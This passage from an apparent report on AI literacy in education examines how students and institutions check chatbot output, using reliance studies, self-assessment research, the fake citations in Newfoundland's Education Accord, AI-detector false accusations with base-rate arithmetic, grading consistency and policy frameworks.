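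If she had stopped after the first step and not taken a minute to read the abstract, she would have had a real article on the right subject in a good journal, but her answer would still have been wrong.

If a student searches for an article the chatbot cited and finds nothing, the chatbot may have invented the article or garbled the title of a real one. The student can search for the author's name and look through the journal's contents for the year cited. If she still finds nothing, she should drop the reference. The claim may still be true, but she has no evidence for it.

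Teachers can use the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results for this kind of exercise. *Fact-Checking Google's AI Overviews With Students* (Ofgang, 2026), an opinion article, cites an analysis for The New York Times that found the summaries accurate about nine times out of ten. Ofgang has students ask Google about things they know well, such as their school or their local train, until they find a falsehood. They then check the sources and explain what went wrong. Students should also count the right answers, because finding one error doesn't show how rare errors are.

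### When a second AI is a separate check

Asking another chatbot is faster than reading an abstract, and Yazan and colleagues suggest it as an alternative to web search. In their experiment, people who used other AI tools more were more accurate. But individuals were no more accurate on the questions where they used these tools more than usual, so people who consult several AI tools may just be better at this kind of task. The researchers also did not record the other tools' answers.

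The value of a second opinion depends on whether the two chatbots make the same mistakes. Suppose each correctly answers 90 out of 100 multiple-choice questions with four options. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about one question, and when they are both wrong, they will pick the same wrong option a third of the time. An answer they agree on then has about a 0.4% chance of being wrong.

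Suppose the second chatbot repeats 5 of the first one's 10 errors and makes its other 5 on questions the first gets right. They agree on 90 answers, and 5 of those (5.6%) are wrong. That is lower than the 10% error rate for one chatbot alone, but about fourteen times the rate the student would expect if she assumed their errors were unrelated.

Chatbots from different companies learn from much of the same text and may find the same web pages. If two chatbots rely on the same popular website that calls the elephants first, their agreement is only one piece of evidence. A student can make the second check more independent by using another company's model and, to avoid sycophancy, asking the original question without mentioning the first answer. Then she should compare the sources. Agreement is stronger evidence if one chatbot relies on the 2001 study and the other on a textbook than if both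 cite the same blog.

Disagreement is useful even when the chatbots are not fully independent, because at least one of them must be wrong. In the second example, they disagree on 10 questions, and each is right on 5 of them. A student who chose between them by instinct would do no better than chance, but she would know which 10 questions to look up. Asking the same chatbot "are you sure?", which is close to what the most trusting participants did, does not add a new source.

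### Which claims to check when time is short

Nobody can check every claim. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that 88% of statements in conversations about finding information contain a claim worth checking. Caulfield and Wineburg report that even 30 seconds of searching for context can improve people's judgement. Thirty seconds may be enough to learn that a painting was behind glass, but the professional fact-checkers took more than three minutes on average to trace the minimum wage article to Berman.

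Students can catch some errors before searching by comparing the answer with the exact words of the question. When asked which country has the most forest per person, the chatbot in the experiment answered French Guiana, which is a territory of France. When asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people, it named the Anopheles mosquito. Yazan and colleagues expected a tigress that hunted in Nepal and India. Words such as "first", "only" and "largest" deserve the same attention, because one counterexample makes them false. Facts that change also deserve it. Suriname was the correct answer to the forest question during the experiment, but newer figures put Guyana ahead soon afterwards.

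After that, the best claims to check are those that would do the most damage if wrong. A student writing about who started the American Revolutionary War should look up who fired first at Lexington before how many British soldiers died. If her essay is about casualties, she should look up the deaths first. A claim about a medicine dose comes before either, even if she is fairly sure of it.

A student should also check an occasional claim she doesn't doubt, chosen at random. If an answer contains 12 claims, one of them wrong, and she has time to check four, a random choice has a one in three chance of including the error. That is worse than a well-informed choice, but it can catch a mistake she would never have suspected.

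## Usage records and surveys: what students do without an experimenter

People in an experiment know that someone is studying them, and the researchers usually choose the questions. A student at home decides when to open a chatbot, what to ask and whether to look anything up. Records of conversations show what students type and how the chatbot replies. Surveys can cover what the records miss, such as whether students checked a textbook, but they depend on students' memory and honesty.

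### Quiz conversations from 2023

In autumn 2023, students at Johns Hopkins University in the United States met in small, student-led groups to work on problems from introductory courses such as physics and economics. For three weeks, researchers replaced the human partners with ChatGPT-4 during the first half hour, while the students took a short quiz. Of the 216 students who could use the chatbot, 182 consulted it on at least one problem. In *Do Students Rely on AI?*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) analysed 315 of their conversations with it, each covering one student's work on one problem.

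They sorted the conversations by four yes-or-no criteria: whether the chatbot's reply was correct, whether it addressed what the student had asked, whether the student followed it, and whether the student's final answer was right. A wrong reply counted as not addressing the question, which leaves twelve possible outcomes. Teaching assistants graded the final answers. GPT-4o judged the other three criteria, after agreeing with human coders more than 85% of the time on a small set of test cases.

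| Chatbot's reply | Followed, answer right | Followed, answer wrong | Not followed, answer right | Not followed, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and relevant | 65 | 66 | 35 | 46 |
| Right but irrelevant | 1 | 1 | 6 | 39 |
| Wrong | 17 | 13 | 9 | 17 |

These counts add up to 315. A note under the original table gives 46 instead of 1 for students who followed a correct but irrelevant reply and failed. The note must be an error, because 46 would bring the total to 360. With a count of 1, students followed the chatbot in 163 conversations, or about 52%, which matches the share given elsewhere in the paper.

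Students ignored a correct and relevant reply and got the problem wrong in 46 conversations (14.6%), and followed a wrong reply and got it wrong in only 13 (4.1%). Zheng and colleagues conclude that the students did not rely too much on AI. But correct and relevant replies were almost four times as common as wrong ones, so students had many more chances to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice. They were hardly selective, following 131 of the 212 correct and relevant replies (62%) and 30 of the 56 wrong ones (54%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

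The categories are also imprecise. Students who followed a wrong reply got the problem right 17 times out of 30, a slightly better rate than those who followed a right and relevant one. This may be chance, but the labelling rules could also explain it. GPT-4o had to mark a whole conversation as wrong if any of the chatbot's messages contained a wrong answer, even if a later message corrected it. A reply also counted as right if it correctly answered the student's message, whether or not it solved the quiz problem.

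The most common outcome was that a student followed a correct and relevant reply and still got the problem wrong. One student asked for the formula relating heat to entropy and received ΔS = Q/T, where T is the absolute temperature. She answered 100/20, while a classmate who received the same formula gave the correct answer, 100/293. The first student had apparently used 20 degrees Celsius instead of 293 kelvin. Checking the formula in a textbook would not have revealed her mistake, because she made it when applying the formula.

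Many of these students were new to chatbots. Some asked questions such as "Can this be solved using L'Hopital's Rule?" without including the problem, and 87 of the 182 consulted ChatGPT on only one problem. They had also spent eight weeks working with human partners, whom they probably trusted more. Students now have much more practice. Stephenson and Armstrong (2026), in *New HEPI and Kortext Report*, found that 95% of 1,054 British undergraduates used AI and 94% used it for assessed work. In a RAND survey reported by eSchool News (2026), the share of US students from middle school to college who use AI for homework rose from 48% to 62% between May and December 2025.

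An experienced user would probably paste in the whole problem. In the 2023 conversations, students whose messages closely resembled the quiz question were more likely to follow the reply. Today's students may therefore ignore fewer right answers but follow a larger share of the wrong ones, although there are fewer wrong ones.

### Conversations and later performance

The quiz records end when the student submits an answer, so they don't show what the student could do afterwards without help. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) measured how adults performed alone after working with an AI assistant. They recruited 139 people online to solve endgame puzzles in Connect Four and 111 to solve them in Othello. Each person solved one puzzle with an assistant based on GPT-5.5, then one or two similar puzzles alone. The researchers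 set the tasks but let people talk to the assistant however they liked. They gave the assistant the best next move, so that differences in its accuracy would not affect the results, and allowed it to reveal the move to anyone who asked.

People who thought aloud in the conversation tended to play better alone afterwards (a correlation of 0.36, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). An example of thinking aloud is "I want the middle column because it blocks two of his lines." People who asked directly for the solution tended to play worse (−0.22). Later play also tended to be better when the assistant had explained the position (0.23) and worse when it had simply given the next move (−0.24).

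These correlations are modest, and they don't show that thinking aloud caused the better play, since someone who already understands the game has more thoughts to put into words. The researchers excluded people who called themselves skilled players and had everyone make a first move before the assistant appeared, but one move is a crude test of ability. The evidence against asking for solutions is stronger because the Turkish school experiment varied the kind of help students got, and there too students did worse on the exam after using a chatbot that gave answers. Evidence that thinking aloud helps comes from the experiments on self-explanation, few of which involved chatbots.

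The participants were not students, and they had to pass a prompt-writing test to take part. Still, the two ways of using a chatbot are easy to recognise in schoolwork. A survey of 1,017 American teenagers by Common Sense Media (2026) suggests that they use AI to get direct answers nearly as often as to brainstorm or check their work.

### Errors in feedback that students found useful

Because the board-game assistant knew the best move, we can learn little from its conversations about what happens when a chatbot is wrong. In the Munich mock exam, however, Herklotz and colleagues found real errors in 7% of GPT-4's feedback messages. The average student received 34 messages, of which two or three were faulty.

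Two of the 38 exam questions produced 64 of the 167 faulty messages, while thirteen produced none. One of the two was the question about children in the household. The other depended on a new table from the preceding question, but 34 feedback messages still used the earlier figures. Some students read that they had apparently used the wrong table when they had used the right one.

A student can discover that mistake by looking at the exam again. Other errors are harder to see and could mislead her about statistics. Spearman's correlation compares ranks, so it suits data with an order but no fixed distances, such as school grades. Six messages gave the impression that it works only for measurements such as height and weight. Another message stated that students can estimate a median for nominal or ordinal data "as long as the data can be ordered". Nominal data, such as eye colours, have no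 order by definition, so the statement contradicts itself, but a student would have to know what "nominal" means to notice.

In a survey at the end of the course, 93% of the students who had taken the mock exam rated the feedback as rather or very useful. That may be fair, since most of the messages were correct, but it doesn't show whether students noticed the faulty ones. The platform let them ask further questions about every message, but they very rarely did. The audit can count the errors students received, but it can't show how many they believed. Experiments with planted errors suggest that students would have missed many of them.

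### How often students say they check

The best large survey of students checking AI answers in 2026 comes from King's College London. According to The Policy Institute at King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), the polling company Opinium surveyed 1,000 university students in Great Britain in April and weighted the results to match the student population by gender, age and level of study. Times Higher Education's *Most students report AI errors but only half often check content* (2026) reports their answers about checking.

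| How often students verify AI output | Share |
|---|---|
| Always | 15% |
| Usually | 28% |
| Rarely or never | 19% |
| All other answers | 38% |

43% say they always or usually check, somewhat less than the "half" in the headline, with a sampling error of about three points either way. Among students who use AI, 85% had found some problem with its output. Factual errors were the most common (37%), followed by fabrications such as invented sources or statistics (31%). These figures include only the errors that students recognised, so a student who never checks may have received just as many and reported none.

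The survey cannot show what students mean by checking. One student may trace a claim to its source, while another may reread the answer and decide it sounds right. Some may ask a chatbot. Black Country Radio's *Nearly half of young people trust AI over a human for fact-checking* (2026) reports the survey result stated in its title. Failing to check is also not always a mistake, since a student who asks for ten possible essay topics has little to verify.

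In *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, Hossain (2026) examined in more detail how students use AI. The 382 participants, all at one American university, rated 20 statements about their writing from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Hossain grouped the statements into four types of reliance and assigned each student to the type whose statements they rated highest on average.

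| Type | Share of students | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 34.3% | "I verify facts in AI-generated text against authoritative sources." |
| Instrumental | 30.9% | "I use generative AI tools to rephrase complex sentences in my drafts." |
| Dialogic | 30.4% | "I engage in multiple prompt rounds to co-develop text with AI." |
| Dependent | 4.5% | "I incorporate AI suggestions into drafts with minimal revision." |

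The types are useful as descriptions because two students who use a chatbot equally often may use it very differently. One engineering student described his checking as "trying to disprove it almost", which meant going back to the textbook. A survey that measured only how often he used AI would have missed this.

The types are weaker as measurements. Students who scored high on the Instrumental statements usually scored high on the Dialogic ones too (a correlation of 0.77), and the statistical analysis did not separate the two. It did split the Strategic statements into those about using AI deliberately and those about checking its output, so a student could count as Strategic mainly because she plans her use of AI, even if she checks little of its output.

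The Strategic group also includes students who hardly use AI. About 13% of the 361 students (roughly 47) said in answer to an open question that they refused to use it on principle, and their ratings gave them a Strategic profile. If all of them were placed in the Strategic group, they made up more than a third of its 131 members.

Strategic students scored lowest on every measure of writing success, and Dependent students scored highest on most of them. On writing quality, for example, Strategic students averaged 2.4 out of 7 and Dependent students averaged 5.2. Hossain explains that students rated their agreement with statements about using AI to achieve these things. A student who writes a good essay by herself has to disagree with them, so her low score doesn't measure how well she writes.

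The small Dependent group is not good evidence that uncritical use is rare, because few people like to describe themselves as uncritical. Hossain also found that students with higher AI literacy were much less likely to be Dependent than Strategic, but the students rated their own literacy, on statements such as "I can detect errors and bias in AI-generated content." People who say they can find errors also tend to say they look for them, and neither answer is evidence that they find any.

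### How well people judge themselves

Researchers can test such self-descriptions by comparing them with performance. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, 2024) gave 246 American adults 20 logic questions from a law school admission test and required them to consult GPT-4o at least once on each. Participants got about 13 right, three more than people without AI in an earlier study, but thought they had got about 17. A second study, with 452 people, added a group without AI and offered money for accurate estimates. The results were much the same.

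People also overrate themselves without AI, and those who score lowest usually do so most, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. With AI, this difference disappeared, and low and high scorers alike overestimated their results. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most participants rarely sent more than one message per question. They often copied the question into the chat and accepted the answer.

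*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) suggests why AI might make self-assessment harder. Beginners' essays used to read like beginners' work, so students could judge their ability partly from what they wrote. With AI, a beginner can produce an expert's essay. This explanation is plausible for written work. It fits the logic test less well, because participants only chose between given options, though GPT-4o's fluent explanations may have had a similar effect.

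Fernandes and colleagues also found that people who scored higher on an AI literacy scale were more confident and judged their results less accurately. The scale consisted of self-ratings, so this finding doesn't show that learning about AI makes people overconfident. People who overrate their knowledge of AI may also overrate their test results, regardless of what they have learned.

A better method is to compare people's self-ratings with their scores on an AI exam. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, did this with 288 teachers and trainee teachers in Taiwan. Participants rated themselves on statements such as "I am skilled in using AI applications to help me complete daily tasks", then answered multiple-choice questions on the same broad areas. One question asked which classroom task calls for a high "temperature", the setting that makes a chatbot's output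 more varied. The correct answer was brainstorming designs for a video game character.

Teachers' self-ratings correlated with their test scores at only 0.07 to 0.24. Short questionnaires are imprecise, which lowers correlations, but correcting for this would raise the highest figure only to about 0.32. Some of the mismatch may come from the test questions, since a teacher can be skilled at daily tasks without having heard of the temperature setting. Even so, a school would learn little about which teachers need training by asking them to rate themselves.

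The teachers erred in both directions. Zhang and colleagues identified a group of 43 who rated themselves high but scored low, and a group of 59 who rated themselves low but scored about average. High and low are relative to the other teachers, so the groups don't show how many teachers overrate themselves in absolute terms.

The paper is inconsistent about training. Its results section reports overestimation only among teachers who had already learned about AI. Its discussion says these teachers overestimated themselves less than untrained teachers did, and associates training with more balanced self-assessment. The group data support the results section, because none of the three groups of untrained teachers combined high self-ratings with low scores. But the study did not follow anyone through a course, so it cannot show that training caused the overestimation.

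Evidence from students is more limited. In Hosseini's database course, students who rated their AI literacy higher tended to do worse on a short test of it (a correlation of −0.39), but with about a dozen students, this could easily be chance. Among the French pupils in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, self-ratings predicted neither behaviour nor scores.

### Why records and surveys may disagree

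Surveys and records can give different figures even if every student answers truthfully, because surveys count students and records count conversations. In a class of 20, for example, ten students might each have two conversations a week with a chatbot and check every answer, while the other ten each have 18 and check nothing. Half of the class would correctly say in a survey that they always check, but only 20 of the 200 conversations in the records, or 10%, would include a check.

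Records can also understate how much students check AI answers. If a student reads a reply, closes the window and opens her textbook, the log shows only that she stopped typing. In the Johns Hopkins data, a student who rejected a reply because she found a flaw looks the same as one who lost interest. Logs come from platforms that researchers can see, and students may ask for answers more freely on their own accounts.

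Surveys, by contrast, are more likely to overstate how often students check, since students know they are supposed to. Before the American lessons in lateral reading, students said they checked information fairly often, but few did so successfully in a test. The test measured skill as well as habit, so some of the others may have tried to check and failed. Surveys are better for learning students' reasons. Chat logs would not have revealed the students who refuse to use AI on principle, because those students have no conversations to record.

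Researchers could learn more by surveying students and recording the same students' work, including the pages they open outside the chatbot. But tracking software can make participants drop out, as many adults did in the web-search study. If the students least willing to be tracked also check answers least, even the combined records would overstate how carefully the class checks.

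## Incidents and school rules: when teachers and institutions must check

Teachers and officials tell students to check what AI gives them, but they don't always check it themselves. A Canadian province published an education plan citing works that do not exist, and an Australian university accused honest students of cheating after software wrongly flagged their essays.

### An education plan with invented references

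On 28 August 2025, Newfoundland and Labrador released its Education Accord, a ten-year plan for education from early childhood to university. Two education professors at Memorial University, Anne Burke and Karen Goodnough, had led the work for 18 months, and the province had spent more than $755,000 on it. The Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Education Accord NL Available to the Public* (2025) lists focus groups, teacher working groups and a public survey among the plan's sources. One of the plan's 110 recommendations was to teach students and teachers about AI, including its ethics.

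Two weeks later, the public broadcaster CBC reported that at least 15 of the cited sources did not exist. The government confirmed this, according to the radio station VOCM (2025). One of the sources was a 2008 film called *Schoolyard Games*, supposedly from Canada's National Film Board. Jacobs reports in *Education report promoting AI ethics under fire for fake sources* that the board confirmed it has no such film. Plagiarism Today's *Education Plan Cites Nonexistent Sources* (2025) links the entry to a University of Victoria handout on formatting references.

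The handout, UVic Libraries' *APA Style Guide* (2022), lists the film on page 7 with a producer and a director. A note on page 1 says that many of the examples are fictitious. The next entry after the film is a real episode of *Game of Thrones*, so someone who saw only that page could not tell which entry was made up. An LLM trained on the handout could have learned the entry for the film like any other reference. But a person could also have copied it by mistake while formatting the list, so the film alone does not prove that anyone used AI.

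People who had not written the plan checked its references. Aaron Tucker, who teaches English at Memorial University and studies the history of AI in Canada, noticed that some were fabricated. Memorial's *HSS Highlights* (2025) names two more of the university's academics, a geographer and a political scientist, who thought AI might have produced them. The physicist James LeBlanc began his own review after reading CBC's report. He explains in The Independent's *PCs ‘not prioritizing’ review of AI policies following Education Accord scandal* that the fakes were easy to find because some of the plan's key statements had only one reference, and it was false.

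Officials and the co-chairs disagreed about the cause. According to VOCM, the co-chairs first said the errors arose during final editing and formatting. The education minister, Bernard Davis, called the idea that AI had generated the document "preposterous". On 15 September, the co-chairs told CBC they could only assume the errors had happened within government. In November, after an election brought in a new government, the education department acknowledged that AI had generated the false citations. In the statement quoted in The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government*, the department did not say who used AI or at what stage.

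The government took the plan offline and hired an outside firm to check every reference. The government first expected to finish within weeks, then promised a corrected version for the new year. NLTA (2025), the province's teachers' association, pointed out that teachers across the province had taken part in the consultation. The new premier's office said it was "not prioritizing" a review of its AI policies. The Independent found at least four nonexistent citations in a second government report, a $1.6 million health staffing plan by the consulting firm Deloitte.

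Davis defended the Accord by saying that the errors were a very small fraction of about 450 citations. (He also gave the plan's length as 118 pages, when it was 418.) There were at least 15 errors, or about 3% of the citations, but the percentage doesn't show how much depended on each reference. A fake reference matters less when nine others support the same statement than when it is the only one, because then readers have no evidence for the statement.

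Checking the references would have cost little compared with the plan itself. If exactly 15 of the 450 were fake, an editor who looked up 20 at random would have had about a 50% chance of finding at least one, and looking up 60 would have raised that to about 89%. At two minutes each, it would take 15 hours to check that all 450 sources exist, and much longer to check whether they support the text.

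Repairing the plan also requires checking whether the evidence as a whole supports each claim. If an editor only replaces a fake reference with a real one that agrees with the sentence, the list will look sound, but the claim will still be unchecked. In his reply to the teachers' association, the new premier, Tony Wakeham, proposed checking the assumptions behind each recommendation, which is a better approach. Many recommendations may survive this, since the co-chairs say that all 110 came from the ideas of people in the province, and a teacher's suggestion can be right even if the study cited for it was invented.

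The province already had a policy on responsible AI use for public servants when the Accord came out. In May 2025, a minister had said that AI training for all government employees was under way. It is not known whether the people who handled the references had received this training, but the policy did not ensure that anyone looked the references up.

### Honest students accused of cheating

In October 2025, Australia's ABC News reported that Australian Catholic University had wrongly accused students of using AI to cheat. The university had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI. Staff had been using Turnitin's AI detector, which estimates how much of an essay an AI wrote.

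One final-year nursing student was accused of cheating while she was on a hospital placement and applying for jobs. The university took six months to clear her, and in the meantime her transcript listed her results as withheld. She believes this was part of the reason she missed out on a graduate position. Accused students had, in effect, to prove that they had not cheated by handing over handwritten notes and even their internet search histories.

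The university's deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, told ABC the figures were substantially overstated. She also said investigators had dismissed about a quarter of referrals, and she conceded that some investigations had been too slow. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025 after finding it ineffective.

A quarter of referrals is not the detector's error rate, because some referrals had nothing to do with AI and some rested on other evidence. Investigators may also have upheld cases against students who had not cheated, and dismissed cases they could not prove against students who had. Measuring the error rate requires running the detector on essays whose authors are known.

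### Why rare false alarms matter

Even if an AI detector flags few honest students, many of the students it flags may be honest. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 students each hand in an essay, and AI wrote 100 of them. The detector catches 80% of the AI essays and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones. It makes 80 correct accusations and 18 false ones (2% of 900), so about 18% of the accused students are innocent. The chance that a flagged student cheated is therefore about 82%, not the 98% a teacher might assume from the 2% false alarm rate.

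The result also depends on how many students cheat. If AI wrote only 20 of the 1,000 essays, the same detector would correctly flag 16 and wrongly flag about 20, so more than half of the accused students would be innocent. Psychologists call ignoring this starting proportion the base-rate fallacy.

Detectors differ greatly in accuracy. OpenAI released one in early 2023 and withdrew it within six months because it was inaccurate. Turnitin claimed in the same year that its detector caught about 85% of AI writing and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of documents. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas independently tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on human and AI texts. The best, Pangram, made almost no errors of either kind and was the only one to keep false alarms to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy. The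 table applies these rates to the class in which AI wrote 100 of the 1,000 essays.

| Detector | AI essays caught, of 100 | Honest essays flagged, of 900 | Share of accusations that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative example | 80 | 18 | 18% |
| OpenAI's withdrawn detector, by its own figures | 26 | 81 | 76% |
| Turnitin, by its 2023 claims | 85 | up to 9 | up to 10% |
| Pangram, at the 0.5% limit | nearly 100 | up to 4 or 5 | up to about 4% |

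The last row shows that early detectors' failures are no longer a good reason to say that detection can't work. But Jabarian and Imas tested texts such as news articles, reviews and novel excerpts, and results may differ for student essays or newer AI models. The number of false accusations also grows with the number of essays. When Vanderbilt University in the United States turned off Turnitin's detector in 2023, it noted that it had submitted 75,000 papers the year before, so a 1% false-alarm rate would have meant about 750 wrong flags. A 0.5% rate would still have meant about 375.

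AI detectors wrongly flag some students more often than others. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of them as AI-generated, but they made few such mistakes on essays by American eighth graders. Many detectors of that time looked for predictable wording, since LLMs tend to choose likely words. People writing in a second language often do the same because they have a smaller vocabulary. The 61% figure is too old to apply to current products, but they are still worth testing for this bias. If a student's style triggers a detector once, it will probably do so again, so a second flag adds little evidence that she cheated.

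A different kind of evidence, such as a conversation with the student, adds more. Suppose a teacher talks with each of the 98 students flagged in the illustrative example about how they wrote their essays. If the teacher then clears 90% of the innocent students and mistakenly clears 20% of the guilty ones, 64 correct accusations and about 2 false ones remain. The share of accusations that are false falls from 18% to about 3%. These rates are invented, and a nervous student may explain her own work badly. Drafts and version histories can also help if students know in advance to keep them.

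### What incidents leave out

Neither case shows how often educators make such mistakes. Newspapers report an error when one person misses it and somebody else finds it later. They hardly ever report that an editor deleted a fake reference before publication or that a teacher rightly ignored a detector's result. There is no count of the errors that were caught in time or of those still undiscovered.

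The number of incidents is therefore a poor measure of how careful people are. If AI puts fake references into 1,000 reports in each of two countries, editors in the first might correct 950 of them, and readers might later expose 10 of the remaining 50. In the second, editors might correct only 500, and readers might expose 10 of the remaining 500. Both countries would have ten scandals, but the second would have more than twelve times as many reports with fake references in circulation.

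A rise in reported incidents may also mean that more people are looking for them. The Accord had been public for two weeks when a researcher interested in AI examined its references, and journalists found the errors in the Deloitte report soon after the Accord scandal. Similarly, we know about the accused students in Australia who cleared their names, but not about those who accepted a penalty to avoid a dispute.

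### How consistently people and AI grade

Researchers can measure grading errors more directly by having several people or systems grade the same work. For *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English* (2011), Hunter Brimi asked American teachers trained in assessing writing to grade the same student paper out of 100. The 73 who replied gave it scores from 50 to 96.

Examiners mark public exams more consistently because they share a detailed marking scheme, but consistency still varies by subject. Ofqual, the exam regulator in England, compared examiners' marks with those senior examiners had set for the same answers. Its *Marking consistency metrics* (2018) estimates the chance that a student receives the grade the senior examiners would have given at about 96% in mathematics and 52% in combined English language and literature. Students who did not receive that grade usually received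 a neighbouring one.

Two competent examiners can disagree about how many marks an original but untidy argument deserves, and one or two marks can change the grade of a student close to a boundary. These figures therefore do not mean that half of English grades result from careless marking.

For *Grading exams using large language models* (2025), Jonas Flodén had ChatGPT 3.5, which was already outdated, grade 463 exam responses from three master's courses at least three times each. ChatGPT gave the same final grade as the teacher on 30% of the exams and a neighbouring grade on 45%. The remaining quarter were at least two grades apart. It tended to avoid very high and very low scores on individual questions, and had particular trouble with questions tied closely to the lectures, where only the teacher knew what the class had covered.

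A current model would probably do better, but the comparison would have the same two weaknesses. Teachers' grades are imperfect, so some of the disagreement may come from the teacher. And a system that gives every student a middling score will often come close to the teacher's score without assessing the work well. A fair test would have two teachers grade the same exams independently and compare how closely the AI matches each teacher to how closely the teachers match each other.

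A consistent system can also be inaccurate. One that applied the Munich answer key, with its "30 cents", in the same way to every student would be consistent but unfair to everyone who had given the more precise 0.3021 euros.

Schools often promise that a teacher will review the AI's grades, but this is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because even trained tutors made more mistakes when they saw a wrong AI verdict. A teacher could instead grade a random sample before seeing the AI's grades, then look closely at the disagreements. If the AI has badly misgraded 5 out of 100 essays and she grades 20, her sample has about a 68% chance of including at least one of the 5.

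### What official frameworks ask for

In 2024 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, published two frameworks for what students and teachers should know about AI. The *AI competency framework for students* lists 12 competencies in four areas: a human-centred mindset, ethics, techniques and applications, and the design of AI systems. Students are meant to progress from understanding to applying to creating. The framework for teachers lists 15 competencies and adds teaching with AI and using it for professional learning. UNESCO wants people to remain responsible for decisions, which would rule out punishing a student solely because of an AI detector's score.

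In May 2025 the European Commission and the OECD released a draft framework for primary and secondary schools, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, and planned a final version for 2026. The draft groups 22 competences under engaging with AI, creating with AI, managing AI and designing AI. One of them, evaluating whether to accept, revise or reject an AI's output, comes close to selective reliance.

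The OECD also plans to assess media and AI literacy in PISA 2029, its international test of 15-year-olds. Students will work in a simulated environment with online sources and AI tools. This should be more informative than a questionnaire, since people's ratings of their own AI literacy are a poor guide to what they can do. But a country's high score will not show which lessons produced it, because countries differ in much more than their teaching about AI.

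Gecker and Bynum report that 37 U.S. states had published official guidance on AI by August 2026. Schools can use this guidance as a blueprint but are not required to act on it. Utah goes further and requires by law that every district have an AI policy by July 2027. South Carolina has no state guidance, so Charleston's school district, which has 50,000 students, wrote its own policy with help from teachers, students and parents. The district teaches students in its course to "always verify any factual information" from generative AI.

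Students can't check everything, so a workable rule would specify what to check first. The table compares common requirements with the experiments and course studies described so far.

| What the rules ask for | Support from experiments |
|---|---|
| Know how AI works and fails | Weak for reading alone, which made Estonian students reject more right answers. Better for a French workshop with practice, but the evidence comes from one small study |
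| Check facts in other sources | Fairly good for web pages after several lessons in lateral reading. Uncertain for chatbot answers |
| Accept, revise or reject each output for a reason | Good within a single task, where American students who wrote reasons accepted fewer flawed suggestions. No evidence that the habit lasts |
| Know when not to use AI | Indirect. Turkish students learned less after practising with a chatbot that gave answers, but the experiment did not teach them when to avoid it |
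| Disclose AI use | None |
| Have a person review AI output | Mixed. Reviewers often follow wrong advice, especially when they cannot judge the answer themselves |

Disclosure may still be a sensible rule for other reasons. Janna Rosales, who researches technology and ethics at Memorial University, recommends that public institutions state whether they used AI to collect references, proofread or summarise. Such a note in the Education Accord would have alerted readers to check the references first, though the fake ones would still have been there.

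The requirement to design or create AI systems is harder to assess. Students who build a simple model may understand better why it fails, but none of the experiments described so far tested whether building one helps them notice a false sentence in a chatbot's answer. Many of the ethical aims, such as protecting private information, don't depend on error detection, so schools can have good reasons to teach them without such an experiment.

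Officials are also spending a good deal on training teachers. Utah's AI education specialist, Matt Winters, led training for more than 7,000 teachers in a year, almost a third of those in the state's public schools. A team from one Utah district gave over 150 sessions around the state with a $500,000 grant from a local healthcare provider. Strickland (2026) reports in *As Artificial Intelligence Evolves, Teachers Want Up-to-Date Training* that the teachers' union in Newfoundland and Labrador said, a year after the Accord scandal, its members needed professional learning on AI.

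Attendance figures show how many teachers received training, but not whether they became better at finding errors or teaching students to find them. Utah could test this with the teachers it has not yet trained by choosing at random which schools receive training first. Before the second group is trained, it could give teachers in both groups the same set of AI answers to check, some right and some wrong. It could give their students a similar test at the end of the term.
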